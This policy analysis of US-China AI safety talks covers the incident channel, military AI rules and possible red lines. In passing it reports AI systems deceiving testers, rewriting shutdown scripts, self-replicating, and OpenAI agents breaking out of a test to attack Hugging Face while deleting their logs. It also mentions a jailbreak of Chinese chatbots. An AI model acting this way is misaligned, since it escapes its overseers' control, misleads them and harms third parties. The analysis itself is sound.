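Arcesati finds a broader idea of control in an essay that the Party's top theory journal published the day before Xi spoke. The essay suggests to her that the Party may want to preserve human judgment and power in general, whereas Western debates concentrate on superintelligence as a threat to human existence. In the city that pays welfare through an AI agent, an official with the broader concern would want clerks to go on deciding who deserves help, and would be alarmed if the agent made every decision, even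 if it was obedient. An official worried about alignment would be alarmed only if the agent disobeyed, for example by hiding payments from the clerks.

TC260's framework of September 2026 describes models that deceive testers and rewrite their own shutdown scripts. Those are alignment problems, even if the leadership seldom uses the term. Arcesati's doubt therefore no longer applies to the regulators' technical staff, but it still applies to Xi, who has not publicly described such behaviour.

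She also said to watch whether research on technical safety speeds up or Beijing only tightens its control of the industry. When she wrote, there were reports that Beijing might restrict access to its open models, and she could not tell whether it was worried about alignment or about know-how leaking. The export controls proposed in October look more like a response to leaks.

### Fear for Party rule and fear of foreigners

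Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organization, argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that China is debating control against speed, while Americans debate safety against speed. Lee responds to Xi's phrase "human control" by asking "whose control?", and thinks the Party's immediate worry is that the spread of AI will weaken its command over information, data and social order.

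Lee roughly matches the two sides of the debate to parts of the bureaucracy. The security ministry and the internet regulator represent control, while the economic planning agency and the industry ministry represent speed. A smaller group, including people at the science ministry and Shanghai AI Laboratory, studies extreme risks but seems to have far less authority than the others. A Chinese company also has more to fear today from a politically sensitive answer than from a catastrophe years away. Lee admits that the sides overlap. The internet regulator polices content, but it also supervises TC260, which wrote the most explicit Chinese warnings about runaway AI.

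Alex Colville of the China Media Project shows how foreigners can misjudge Chinese commitments on AI safety. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies pledged to protect AI *anquan*, which can mean safety or security. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a "surprising consensus" with foreign developers on safeguards. But the companies could also use *anquan* to mean political limits on what AI says. Ten of them helped with the 2025 standards that put "core socialist values" first. When Colville asked chatbots from two Chinese companies about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, they recommended none and praised government policy.

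Colville's evidence shows that the pledge did not mean quite what Singer hoped. But a list that puts political risks first can still include other real concerns, and Colville accepts that some items match international standards.

The Chinese government has also sacrificed more to protect Party rule than to prevent runaway AI. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) argues that censorship and data rules are among the biggest obstacles to China's own AI ambitions. The government keeps these rules anyway, so its stated concern about political security is probably sincere.

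Henry Gao, who thinks Beijing acts as a rival on AI safety, focuses on the foreign threat. According to Infobae, he read the security minister's September article as a notice to Chinese companies and foreign rivals that China would never trade its data sovereignty or political security for a safety agreement.

Gao's reading fits that article, which presents foreign AI as an active threat. But Gao assumes that the security ministry speaks for the whole government, and eleven days later Xi, who outranks the minister, offered Trump continued dialogue. Gao's argument about the limits of a deal is stronger. A government could share warnings about a runaway model without giving up data or censorship, but it would probably refuse foreign inspectors who wanted to see both.

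Another possibility is that Chinese leaders know about runaway AI and think they could stop it. Lily Kuo opens The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) by imagining that Beijing would "pull the plug", shut down the internet and arrest those responsible. The Chinese state could do this faster than most governments. But officials would have to notice the problem first, and they could not cut the power to a copy of the AI running on servers in another country.

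### Remler's leap

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, concedes more than most sceptics. He accepts that the Party would dislike an uncontrollable AI, but calls it a "huge leap" to conclude from this that Beijing wants a negotiated solution, especially while it believes it is at a disadvantage.

He distinguishes three possibilities that supporters of talks tend to treat as one: Chinese leaders may fear runaway AI, they may think preventing it requires other countries' help, and they may want to negotiate now. If they fear AI built in China, they can tighten their own rules without negotiating. If they negotiated while China was behind, they might also have to accept limits that preserved the American lead.

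The argument is weaker for AI built abroad. If a model escaped from an American laboratory and spread across the internet, China could suffer even if it regulated its own companies well. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that American experts make this point to their Chinese counterparts in unofficial meetings. A Chinese leader who accepted it would want at least a prompt warning from Washington. That is much less than a treaty, so Remler could accept the point and still be right about larger agreements.

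Remler's remark about disadvantage also exposes a disagreement among the analysts.

| Analyst | China's position in the race | Expected effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| Lu | Approaching the frontier | Talks more about safety, to be credible as a leader |
| Chan | Appears to be falling behind | Grows more willing to discuss an agreement |
| McGuire | About eight months behind and hoping to catch up | Refuses real limits, but might accept some if the gap grew much wider |
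| Remler | Sees itself at a disadvantage | Is less likely to want a negotiated solution |

Some of these claims are compatible, because talking about safety, joining negotiations and accepting limits are different actions. But together, the claims can explain Chinese interest in AI safety as self-interest whether China is gaining or losing ground, so its position in the race cannot show whether its leaders are also afraid.

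### Can a statement be both useful and sincere?

Beijing gains diplomatically from warning about AI, so it would have reason to do so even if its leaders were not afraid. That makes the warnings weak evidence of fear, but the diplomatic gains are not evidence that the fear is absent. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer needs regulators to certify its planes before it can sell them, so customers should give little weight to its safety brochure, but they have no reason to think its engineers don't care whether the planes crash.

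China's safety frameworks seem intended both to reduce AI risks and to help Chinese AI sell abroad. An official commentary on the 2025 version, quoted by the China Media Project, says it helps win international trust, "laying the foundation for Chinese AI to expand globally". Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, thinks the English edition of the 2026 version was clearly aimed at Western audiences. But TC260 also published the 2024 version in English, and that version contained much less about loss of control. An export motive explains why China would want a framework and translate it, but not why engineers added detailed descriptions of models escaping from tests, which could as easily put foreign buyers off.

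Cases in which the motives conflict, such as the open-source release of powerful models, are more revealing. Colville wrote in late 2025 that Chinese companies and industry associations had long known about the danger and had offered no concrete fix. He also got DeepSeek and Alibaba chatbots to give accurate instructions for making drugs and weapons, using a trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. That is a failure to prevent misuse, not loss of control, but better safeguards would have helped with both safety and foreign trust, and neither motive had been strong enough to produce them.

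Xi's January speech to the Politburo is evidence against reading such statements as rhetoric, since mentioning loss of control there could win him little abroad. He gave it only one sentence, which suggests that the concern is real but not a leading one.

### Would American statements pass the same tests?

American officials have begun to use similar language. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans to talk with China about what VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) calls "preserving human control". After the Shenzhen summit he told CNBC that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff. A sceptic who distrusts Xi for mixing safety with trade demands would have to distrust Bessent too.

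Americans also expect to gain from safety talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former US officials who value the talks for what they reveal about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Remler himself has recommended talks on military AI partly for appearances. Stokes and Remler (2026) write that if the talks work, the risk of conflict falls, and if China withdraws or grandstands, "Washington looks responsible while Beijing looks recalcitrant". Their motives are mixed, but nobody would conclude that they do not care about war.

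American leaders also put competition first. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that they do think AI is risky, but that when they think about China their "number one concern is technological competition". House Speaker Mike Johnson said rushing AI rules into law would lose the race. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, told a forum, "You cannot do safety from second place", an argument a Chinese official could also use for speeding up.

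Chinese observers apply these tests to the United States. Geopolitechs reports that some ask why a country without a basic federal framework for AI should lead the conversation on safety, or why it does not regulate its own companies before asking others for restraint. They also say Washington tends to offer negotiations when its technological lead is small and apply pressure when it is large. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China, according to Jewish World Review. If these critics conclude that the danger is invented because the motive is selfish, they make the same mistake as their American counterparts.

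Outsiders do see more of what happens inside the American government than inside the Chinese one. Trump called the dangers of AI a "hoax" two months before Bessent spoke of human control, so the administration is visibly divided. American researchers, legislators and company executives also contradict their government openly. According to an article in Lawfare, the Chinese authorities let people discuss job losses and scams, especially as matters of responsible governance, but limit other criticism of AI. If a member of the Politburo thought Xi's concern was exaggerated, or not nearly strong enough, foreigners would be unlikely to hear of it.

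## What have the United States and China agreed in their talks on AI?

By late November 2026, both governments had publicly agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They had also publicly committed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up an incident channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. News reports describe several other points as agreed, including a rule on AI in military operations, but the only evidence for these is statements by President Trump or his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

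### 2024: one meeting and one principle

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The American technical experts wanted to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese foreign policy specialists wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips. The talks produced no results, and the Biden administration never held a second round.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden adviser, blames Beijing. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) quotes him as saying at a May 2026 briefing that the Chinese "weren't really interested in negotiating in good faith on shared risks". McGuire worked for the American side, so his account is not neutral. A simpler explanation is that each delegation wanted something the other could not give. Safety experts cannot lift export controls, and diplomats probably cannot explain how a laboratory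 tests its models. Biden also had only eight months left in office.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement included no inspections and did not cover other weapons. It was also easy to accept, since neither government is likely to have wanted AI to make that decision. But China stated this principle itself, which it does not appear to have done for the broader military rule that Bessent described two years later.

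### May 2026: a conversation about guardrails

AI came up again when Trump went to Beijing in mid-May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software flaws had just alarmed both governments. Before the summit, a White House official said the administration wanted to "open up a conversation" about AI, but that the "formality" of any channel was "yet to be determined".

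After the meeting, it was still unclear what the two sides had agreed on AI. On the flight home on 15 May, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". When they asked which guardrails he meant, he replied, "the guardrails that we talk about all the time". Beijing offered no specifics, according to Tech Times. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) says in its headline that nobody signed anything.

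Six days later Trump described the conversation again and barely mentioned safeguards. He told reporters that Xi had acknowledged "how well we're doing" and had said the two countries were fighting for the lead in AI while the others were far behind (Guldogan (2026), in *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China’s Xi*). In May the two men agreed, at most, that their governments should talk about AI. They went further on trade, planning two standing bodies, one for trade and one for investment.

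### Why China called the September exchange a "first"

Officials next discussed AI in New York on 20 September, 28 months after the Geneva talks. He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles trade with the United States, led the Chinese delegation. Bessent led the American one, with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer.

American officials told the Los Angeles Times that the meeting was primarily about AI development, but Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the talks as consultations on economic and trade issues and mentions AI in one sentence at the end.

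Four days later a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry called this the two countries' "first dialogue on AI" held "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That mechanism is the series of trade talks between He and Bessent, which had reached its eighth round. He could call the dialogue the first because the earlier talks in Geneva were not part of that series.

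Coverage soon dropped the qualifier. According to the summary of *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg 2026), the two countries "just held their first AI dialogue". Xinhua then announced that the "next round" would be in November, which makes September the first, but Turkish reporters, citing the American administration, called the November talks "inaugural". By a plain count of official meetings on AI, Geneva was first, New York second, and the November round would be third.

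Moving AI into the trade talks has a practical advantage, because the people in charge are senior and meet regularly, unlike the Geneva delegations. But the Geneva talks stalled when one side wanted to discuss safety and the other chips, and AI safety now also shares an agenda with tariffs. The ministers responsible for it spend most of their time on trade.

### What the governments announced on 25 and 26 September

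On the Monday after the New York talks, Bessent told reporters that the two sides had agreed to meet again and that the new mechanism was "going to be called the U.S.-China AI Dialogue". He said the United States had "proposed" a way for the countries to notify each other, so China had apparently not yet accepted it. According to a Hungarian report, Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), the mechanism under discussion was for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security.

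Trump did not seem to want even that much. On the morning of his White House meeting with Xi on 24 September, he wrote that he meant to leave AI "exactly where it is", adding, "That is China's position also." According to the Chinese readout of the meeting, Xi offered further dialogue and joint work against misuse. Trump's description of China's position was therefore incomplete at best, which is a reason for caution about his later descriptions of it.

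At the end of the state visit, the United States and China announced that they had agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, another meeting in or by November, and a channel for AI-related incidents. Their accounts match on these main points. The White House posted its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, Washington time, and Xinhua published the Chinese account, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), on 26 September. In China's version, these points were part of an eight-point consensus that was otherwise largely about trade, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

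CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. This was separate from the incident channel, and neither side said how the two would fit together, although an AI system attacking a military network could presumably call for both.

According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House said the two countries' communication channel for AI incidents should help calm serious ones. It did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify a call, or what each side would have to tell the other.

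These gaps would matter in practice. If an AI agent copied itself out of a laboratory in Hangzhou and some of the copies reached rented servers in Virginia, a useful warning would tell the Americans which model it was, how to recognize a copy and what it had been trying to do. A minimal warning might report only that an incident had occurred. Either would satisfy the published text. Giving no warning might also satisfy it if Beijing decided that the incident was not serious.

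A channel between governments is also limited by how quickly companies report to them. OpenAI took about a week to conclude that its agents were probably behind the July attack on Hugging Face, and American officials could hardly have explained the incident to Beijing before then.

Bessent's suggested subjects for the dialogue include autonomous agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other groups outside government, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The first is what safety researchers mean by loss of control, and the United States raised it publicly even though its president had rejected limits on AI. China's announcement mentions only "risks and benefits", although its president had just asked, on the White House lawn, for human control of AI.

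### "Super intelligence" or "artificial intelligence"?

Between Monday and Friday of that week, the American name for the talks changed from Bessent's "AI Dialogue" to the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred term. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use that term.

Trump offered little evidence for this. He wrote after the talks that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, and in November he repeated to reporters that Xi liked it.

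China's Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied it. Mint quotes the ministry as saying that it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording". The ministry called the matter a question of phrasing on which all parties could "seek consensus". In diplomatic language, respecting another country's wording means letting it pass without adopting it. Two days later the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still used the old term, "the artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". Xinhua had called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence from the start.

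Some Western headlines repeated the White House's account. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) includes a summary saying that both leaders "agreed to call AI super intelligence", but the Chinese evidence suggests that only one of them did.

The dispute is mostly about which term Trump prefers, but it could cause trouble if the two sides ever draft rules. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, which by most accounts does not exist yet. Trump uses "super intelligence" for the whole field. A promise about what "SI" may do in war could therefore cover every targeting program now in use, or nothing until superintelligence exists. The Chinese term does not have that problem, though it is vague in other ways.

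### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the talks to the National Committee on US-China Relations, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He said the dialogue should protect both countries from the risks of AI and prevent misunderstandings between them. He also said the two governments were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other. This implies that the channel was not yet running more than six weeks after they announced it.

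He then made a new point, that the Americans "expect" the two countries to share what they have learned about testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment "firmly in command".

An exchange of testing practice is potentially the most useful item in the record for anyone worried about loss of control. China's compulsory tests do not check whether a model obeys an order to stop. Without either side handing over a model, American evaluators could describe how they check for that, and the Chinese could describe what Shanghai AI Laboratory found when it tested models for deception and self-replication.

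Bessent, speaking alone to an American audience, said only "expect" and did not claim that China had accepted the exchange. The September announcements contain nothing about testing, and neither does the sentence on AI in Beijing's summary of the Shenzhen meeting nine days later. No Chinese official has mentioned the exchange, so for now it is an American proposal.

### Shenzhen and the rule on military AI

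Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, with their delegations, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier the United States had tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres abroad, and China had threatened countermeasures.

The Straits Times points out that the Chinese readout repeats Xi's call for human control of AI but leaves out the chip dispute (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

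The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that a human should be involved in "any" military decision made by SI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, a Reuters report). He said they had ruled out letting it be "autonomous for major military actions", and he counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements.

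No known Chinese text confirms the agreement. Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks, as quoted by Rediff, includes a call for AI to remain "under human control" but no mention of the armed forces. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, neither side included the agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

Xi's general principle that AI should stay under human control also applies in war, so nothing in the Chinese account contradicts Bessent. The two presidents may well have informally agreed on the idea in conversation, with Beijing seeing no need to publish it. But endorsing a broad principle doesn't commit China to a particular rule, and China could later deny that such a rule exists without contradicting anything it has published.

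The leaders did issue a written text that day, a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin, who was also in Shenzhen. Xinhua published it as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) and the White House as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four points cover reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. In the last, the leaders repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise talks on nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI, although the 2024 principle on human control could have been added briefly to the point on nuclear weapons.

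Bessent's rule also needs clarifying before anyone could apply it, because the first half covers "any" military decision and the second only "major" actions. For example, the first half seems to forbid a warship's gun that fires automatically at missiles arriving too fast for a sailor to react, but the second seems to allow it. Later in the same interview, Bessent used the narrower version, saying that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved".

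The word "involved" is also vague. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He thinks that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who approves, within seconds, every strike the computer suggests is involved in each one but controls very little, which is an example of passive loss of control.

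The United States has the same temptation. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that at the end of September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

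### Where the "minimum guardrails" came from

Some reports from Shenzhen claimed more than Bessent did. On the day of the meeting, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that the presidents had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for managing AI safety, which sounds like a list of rules.

The phrase comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC that Thursday. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ: Μιλήσαμε με τον Σι για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), which credits Reuters, reports that he and Xi had talked about SI and thought guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, Trump said they had not gone into definitions. The interview, which is the primary source for the phrase, shows that the two men shared an opinion but had no list of guardrails. BigGo reported that opinion as an agreement to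 build some.

Trump went further the next day. "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails," he told a White House press conference, after remarking that the technology might be "too super". *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report published by KJZZ, called this a significant change for a president who had said regulation would help China win. It also found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

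Trump also told Fox News that week that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd reports. But he had declared at the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A joint rule with China need not be "globalist", so the two statements are just about compatible, but they give negotiators very little guidance on what to draft.

Chinese state media treated the guardrails as Trump's idea. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) cites CBS News for the remark that the two countries "could" work together on safeguards, and adds no Chinese confirmation. It quotes Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, who thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. Bessent's remarks to CNBC are consistent with that view. He said that the United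 States "must stay ahead" and that Chinese models were dangerous.

### The two accounts compared

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue"; four days earlier, Bessent's "U.S.-China AI Dialogue" | Dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits; Bessent adds preventing misunderstandings | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
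| Incident channel | Agreed, to help calm serious incidents | Agreed, for "AI-related incidents" |
| Exchange of testing practice | Bessent expects it | Not mentioned |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Nuclear weapons only (2024); otherwise a general call for human control |

The overlap in the table is procedural. Both governments agree to talk and to warn each other. The American column has more than the Chinese one on what AI systems may do and how developers should test them. That is odd given how often Xi has called for human control, but it may partly reflect how the two governments communicate. Bessent gives television interviews, while Beijing publishes a few approved sentences, so Chinese officials could have agreed to more in private than their government has made public.

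### Has anything started?

As of 28 November, there seems to be no public report that the round of talks due that month took place. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House's deadline was "by November". Xinhua's was "in November", so a meeting after that month would miss both deadlines.

Officials can meet without telling the press, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence on its own that the AI dialogue has not met. But China's Commerce Ministry did announce a comparable meeting. It said within a week that the Board of Trade, one of the bodies planned in May, had met for the first time by video on 13 November. The AI dialogue is supposed to involve many of the same people. The presidents' talk in Shenzhen could be counted as the November exchange, though no official appears to have described it that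 way.

The incident channel does not seem to be working either. In September the governments "agreed to establish" it, and on 10 November Bessent said they were still establishing it. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times described a weaker commitment, reporting that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism whose scope and operation remained unclear. That wording may reflect a reporter's caution rather than a retreat by either government, but nobody has named the offices at each end of the channel or reported a test message.

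Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the same newspaper that a key measure of success would be whether the leaders' earlier agreements turned into working arrangements. By that measure, the two countries have made more progress on trade than on AI.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies (G20) in Miami in mid-December. For that meeting, AsiaOne lists the tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January, but not AI.

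## What could the two governments realistically agree on?

The United States and China could realistically agree on how to warn each other about AI incidents and how to test AI models before release. Beijing could accept either step without believing that AI might escape human control, and neither step would require much trust. Limits on AI development that inspectors could check would require much more trust and a much stronger belief in that risk, and neither government has proposed them.

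Two other agreements would be easier to reach than limits but harder than alerts. One is a rule that humans make military decisions. The other is a set of shared red lines, meaning things neither country would let an AI system do.

| Possible agreement | What Beijing would have to fear | Closest Chinese support | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts about incidents | Accidents and misuse | Agreed in September to set up a channel | By discovering an incident that nobody had reported |
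| Exchange of testing methods | Accidents and misuse for most tests, loss of control for some | TC260's descriptions of models that deceive testers | By repeating the tests |
| Human decisions in war | Accidents, such as an attack that nobody ordered | The 2024 principle on nuclear weapons | Hardly at all from outside |
| Shared red lines | Misuse or loss of control, depending on the line | Li Qiang's call at Davos for a red line, which he did not define | By testing released models |
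| Verified limits on development | Loss of control, or falling far behind | None in the leaders' statements | By inspecting chips and data centres |

### Alerts about incidents

A Chinese official who considered runaway AI a fantasy would still want to know if American AI agents were attacking Chinese banks. Fear of accidents or criminals is reason enough to want a warning, which helps explain why both governments could accept the incident channel in September.

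The two governments have not said what a warning must contain, and Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks they should not begin by negotiating that. At a Brookings discussion in October, he recommended "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Each side would start with limited information about worrying incidents, including facts already public, and share more over time. This would give officials practice at little risk, but each government could still withhold the incidents that embarrassed it most.

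Neither government could easily tell if the other had hidden an incident. If an AI system got out of control inside one laboratory and engineers shut it down the same day, the other government would probably never hear of it. But an agent that attacked computers abroad would leave traces there, so a government that hid the attack would risk exposure. Compliance is therefore easiest to check in cross-border cases, which is also when a warning is most useful.

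The two armed forces already have a more developed channel. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that their officers met in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit to discuss safety at sea. They reviewed how each side had applied a set of rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and chose topics for 2027. The officials in charge of the AI channel have no such rules, and no yearly meeting where they could get to know the people they would call in an emergency.

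### A thought experiment: Hugging Face in July 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a useful hypothetical test of what an incident channel could do, since none existed at the time. Beijing would have had some reason to care, because Hugging Face hosts AI models that anyone can download, including many Chinese ones.

| Date | What the companies knew | What Washington could have told Beijing |
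|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken out of a test | Nothing about the cause |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but OpenAI had not yet traced it to its agents | That someone had attacked the site, and what traces to look for |
| 20 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents | Whose agents they were, whether they had stopped and whether any copies might still be running |

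American officials could not have sent a useful alert until 16 July, three days after the attack ended. Chinese developers could then have checked their models for tampering by the intruders. The Americans could also have used the channel to ask whether China was involved. Officials who saw a large, coordinated attack of unknown origin might well have suspected a foreign state, and a private enquiry is less dangerous than a public accusation.

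By 20 July they could have sent a much better message, that the attacker was a group of AI agents and that no government had ordered the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, an independent investigation found that the agents had communicated secretly and had edited and deleted their activity logs. OpenAI's first account of what the agents did could therefore have been wrong. A sensible alert would have separated what the company knew from what it guessed, with corrections to follow. It would also have left out any unrepaired software flaw, since a description could have helped other attackers.

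It is harder to say who would have sent the alert. OpenAI or Hugging Face would first have had to tell the American government, and an official would then have had to decide to tell Beijing. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since called for operators of critical infrastructure and governments to set up "secure channels of communication" about threats and vulnerabilities. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff their own channel or what would happen after an alert.

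The threshold for an alert could also have kept the channel from being used. According to EconoTimes, Bessent has spoken of warnings about serious incidents involving a country's own models. On 16 July nobody knew whose models were involved, so on a literal reading Washington would have had nothing to report until the 20th. Even then, an official could have decided that an attack on one private company was not serious enough to affect national security. In that case, one of the clearest examples so far of AI agents escaping their developer's control would not have led to a call at all.

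Suppose instead that the agents had belonged to a company in Hangzhou. The company would have had to confess to regulators who could punish it. Those regulators would then have had to inform Washington, where some officials were looking for reasons to tighten chip controls. Kendra Schaefer expects Beijing to close itself off after a serious AI accident, which is plausible in such a case. The two governments could reduce the temptation to hide an accident by promising not to use an alert as grounds for new restrictions, though neither Congress nor the Chinese security ministry seems likely to accept that.

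### Exchanging testing methods

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said at the same Brookings discussion that technical exchanges could make AI safer without binding either side to restraints. He wanted experts to compare how they evaluate loss-of-control risks and how they test models that behave differently when they recognize a test. He also asked how to build sandboxes (sealed test environments) that "are actually going to constrain these models".

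Beijing would need to take loss of control seriously to send experts who could discuss those questions. TC260's drafters evidently do, since they describe models that hide their abilities or break out of tests. To discuss tests for data leaks or weapons knowledge, Beijing would only need to be concerned about ordinary accidents and misuse. Bessent has said he expects an exchange on testing. Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. They could compare these requirements without adopting the same law, and each country's regulators would enforce their own.

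Checking a method is fairly easy because the other side can try it. If Shanghai AI Laboratory explained how it measures self-replication, American evaluators could run the same test on an open Chinese model and see whether they got similar results. But sharing exactly how a test works could also let developers train a model to pass it without making the model any safer.

The dispute over distillation limits how far such work could go. Evaluators and developers who want to copy a model both send it thousands of questions and keep the answers. An American company that gave Chinese testers broad access could not easily tell whether they were evaluating its model or copying it. Experts can avoid this problem if each side tests its own models and they exchange methods and results, but then each side has to trust the other's results unless the model is open.

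### Human decisions in war

A government can want humans to make military decisions simply because machines make mistakes. If an AI system mistook a naval exercise for an attack and fired, it could start a war that neither country had chosen. China supports human control over nuclear weapons, but Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention specific limits on military systems.

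The Czech article also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. The difference matters a great deal for a swarm of drones that picks its own targets after launch. If approving the operation were enough, an officer could authorize the mission and leave the individual strikes to the software. If each strike needed confirmation, the drones would have to wait for a reply every time, and an enemy could block those replies by jamming the radio link.

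Udinmwen notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Satellite images can show how many warships a country has, but not whether an officer approved a shot. After an accident, either government could claim that a human had been involved. The two armed forces could agree to keep records of these decisions and compare them after an incident, but that would mean revealing how their weapons work.

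The two governments could start more modestly, by having officers work through scenarios of how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that specialists still lack concrete scenarios of this kind. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. Officers could do this without describing their own systems. The rules for ships and aircraft are a reasonable model because they cover particular kinds of encounter.

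The two militaries also already have a suitable forum, their working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times. The newspaper's report of the Chinese defence ministry's account covers miscalculation in general and does not mention AI. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who run the AI dialogue, are economic officials with no authority over either military.

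### Shared red lines

Red lines on misuse would probably be the easiest to agree on. In September, Xi proposed joint work against the misuse of AI, and Bessent has named the spread of biological weapons to terrorists as a subject for the dialogue. Whatever their views on runaway AI, both governments could say that no developer should release a model that gives expert help with biological weapons.

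Beijing would have to believe that AI systems could copy themselves without permission or disable their own shutdown controls, and that this would be dangerous, before it agreed to ban such behaviour. China's regulators already describe some of this behaviour, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has set its own red lines for self-replication and deception. But Chinese leaders have not said which behaviour they would forbid.

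American testers could check Chinese models more easily than Chinese testers could check American ones. Many leading Chinese models are open, so American testers can download them and try to make them cross a red line. The leading American models are mostly closed, so Chinese testers would depend on whatever access the companies allowed. Foreign testers cannot access models still in development in either country. This is a serious gap, since OpenAI was still testing a model when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

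### Verified limits on development

Connor Leahy, the US executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, wants a much stronger agreement. He told the Los Angeles Times that Washington should seek a verifiable international regime, with mutual monitoring, to ensure that neither country pursues recursive self-improvement, which he considers the most likely "point of no return". In recursive self-improvement, developers use their best AI systems to build better ones, which then help to build the next generation.

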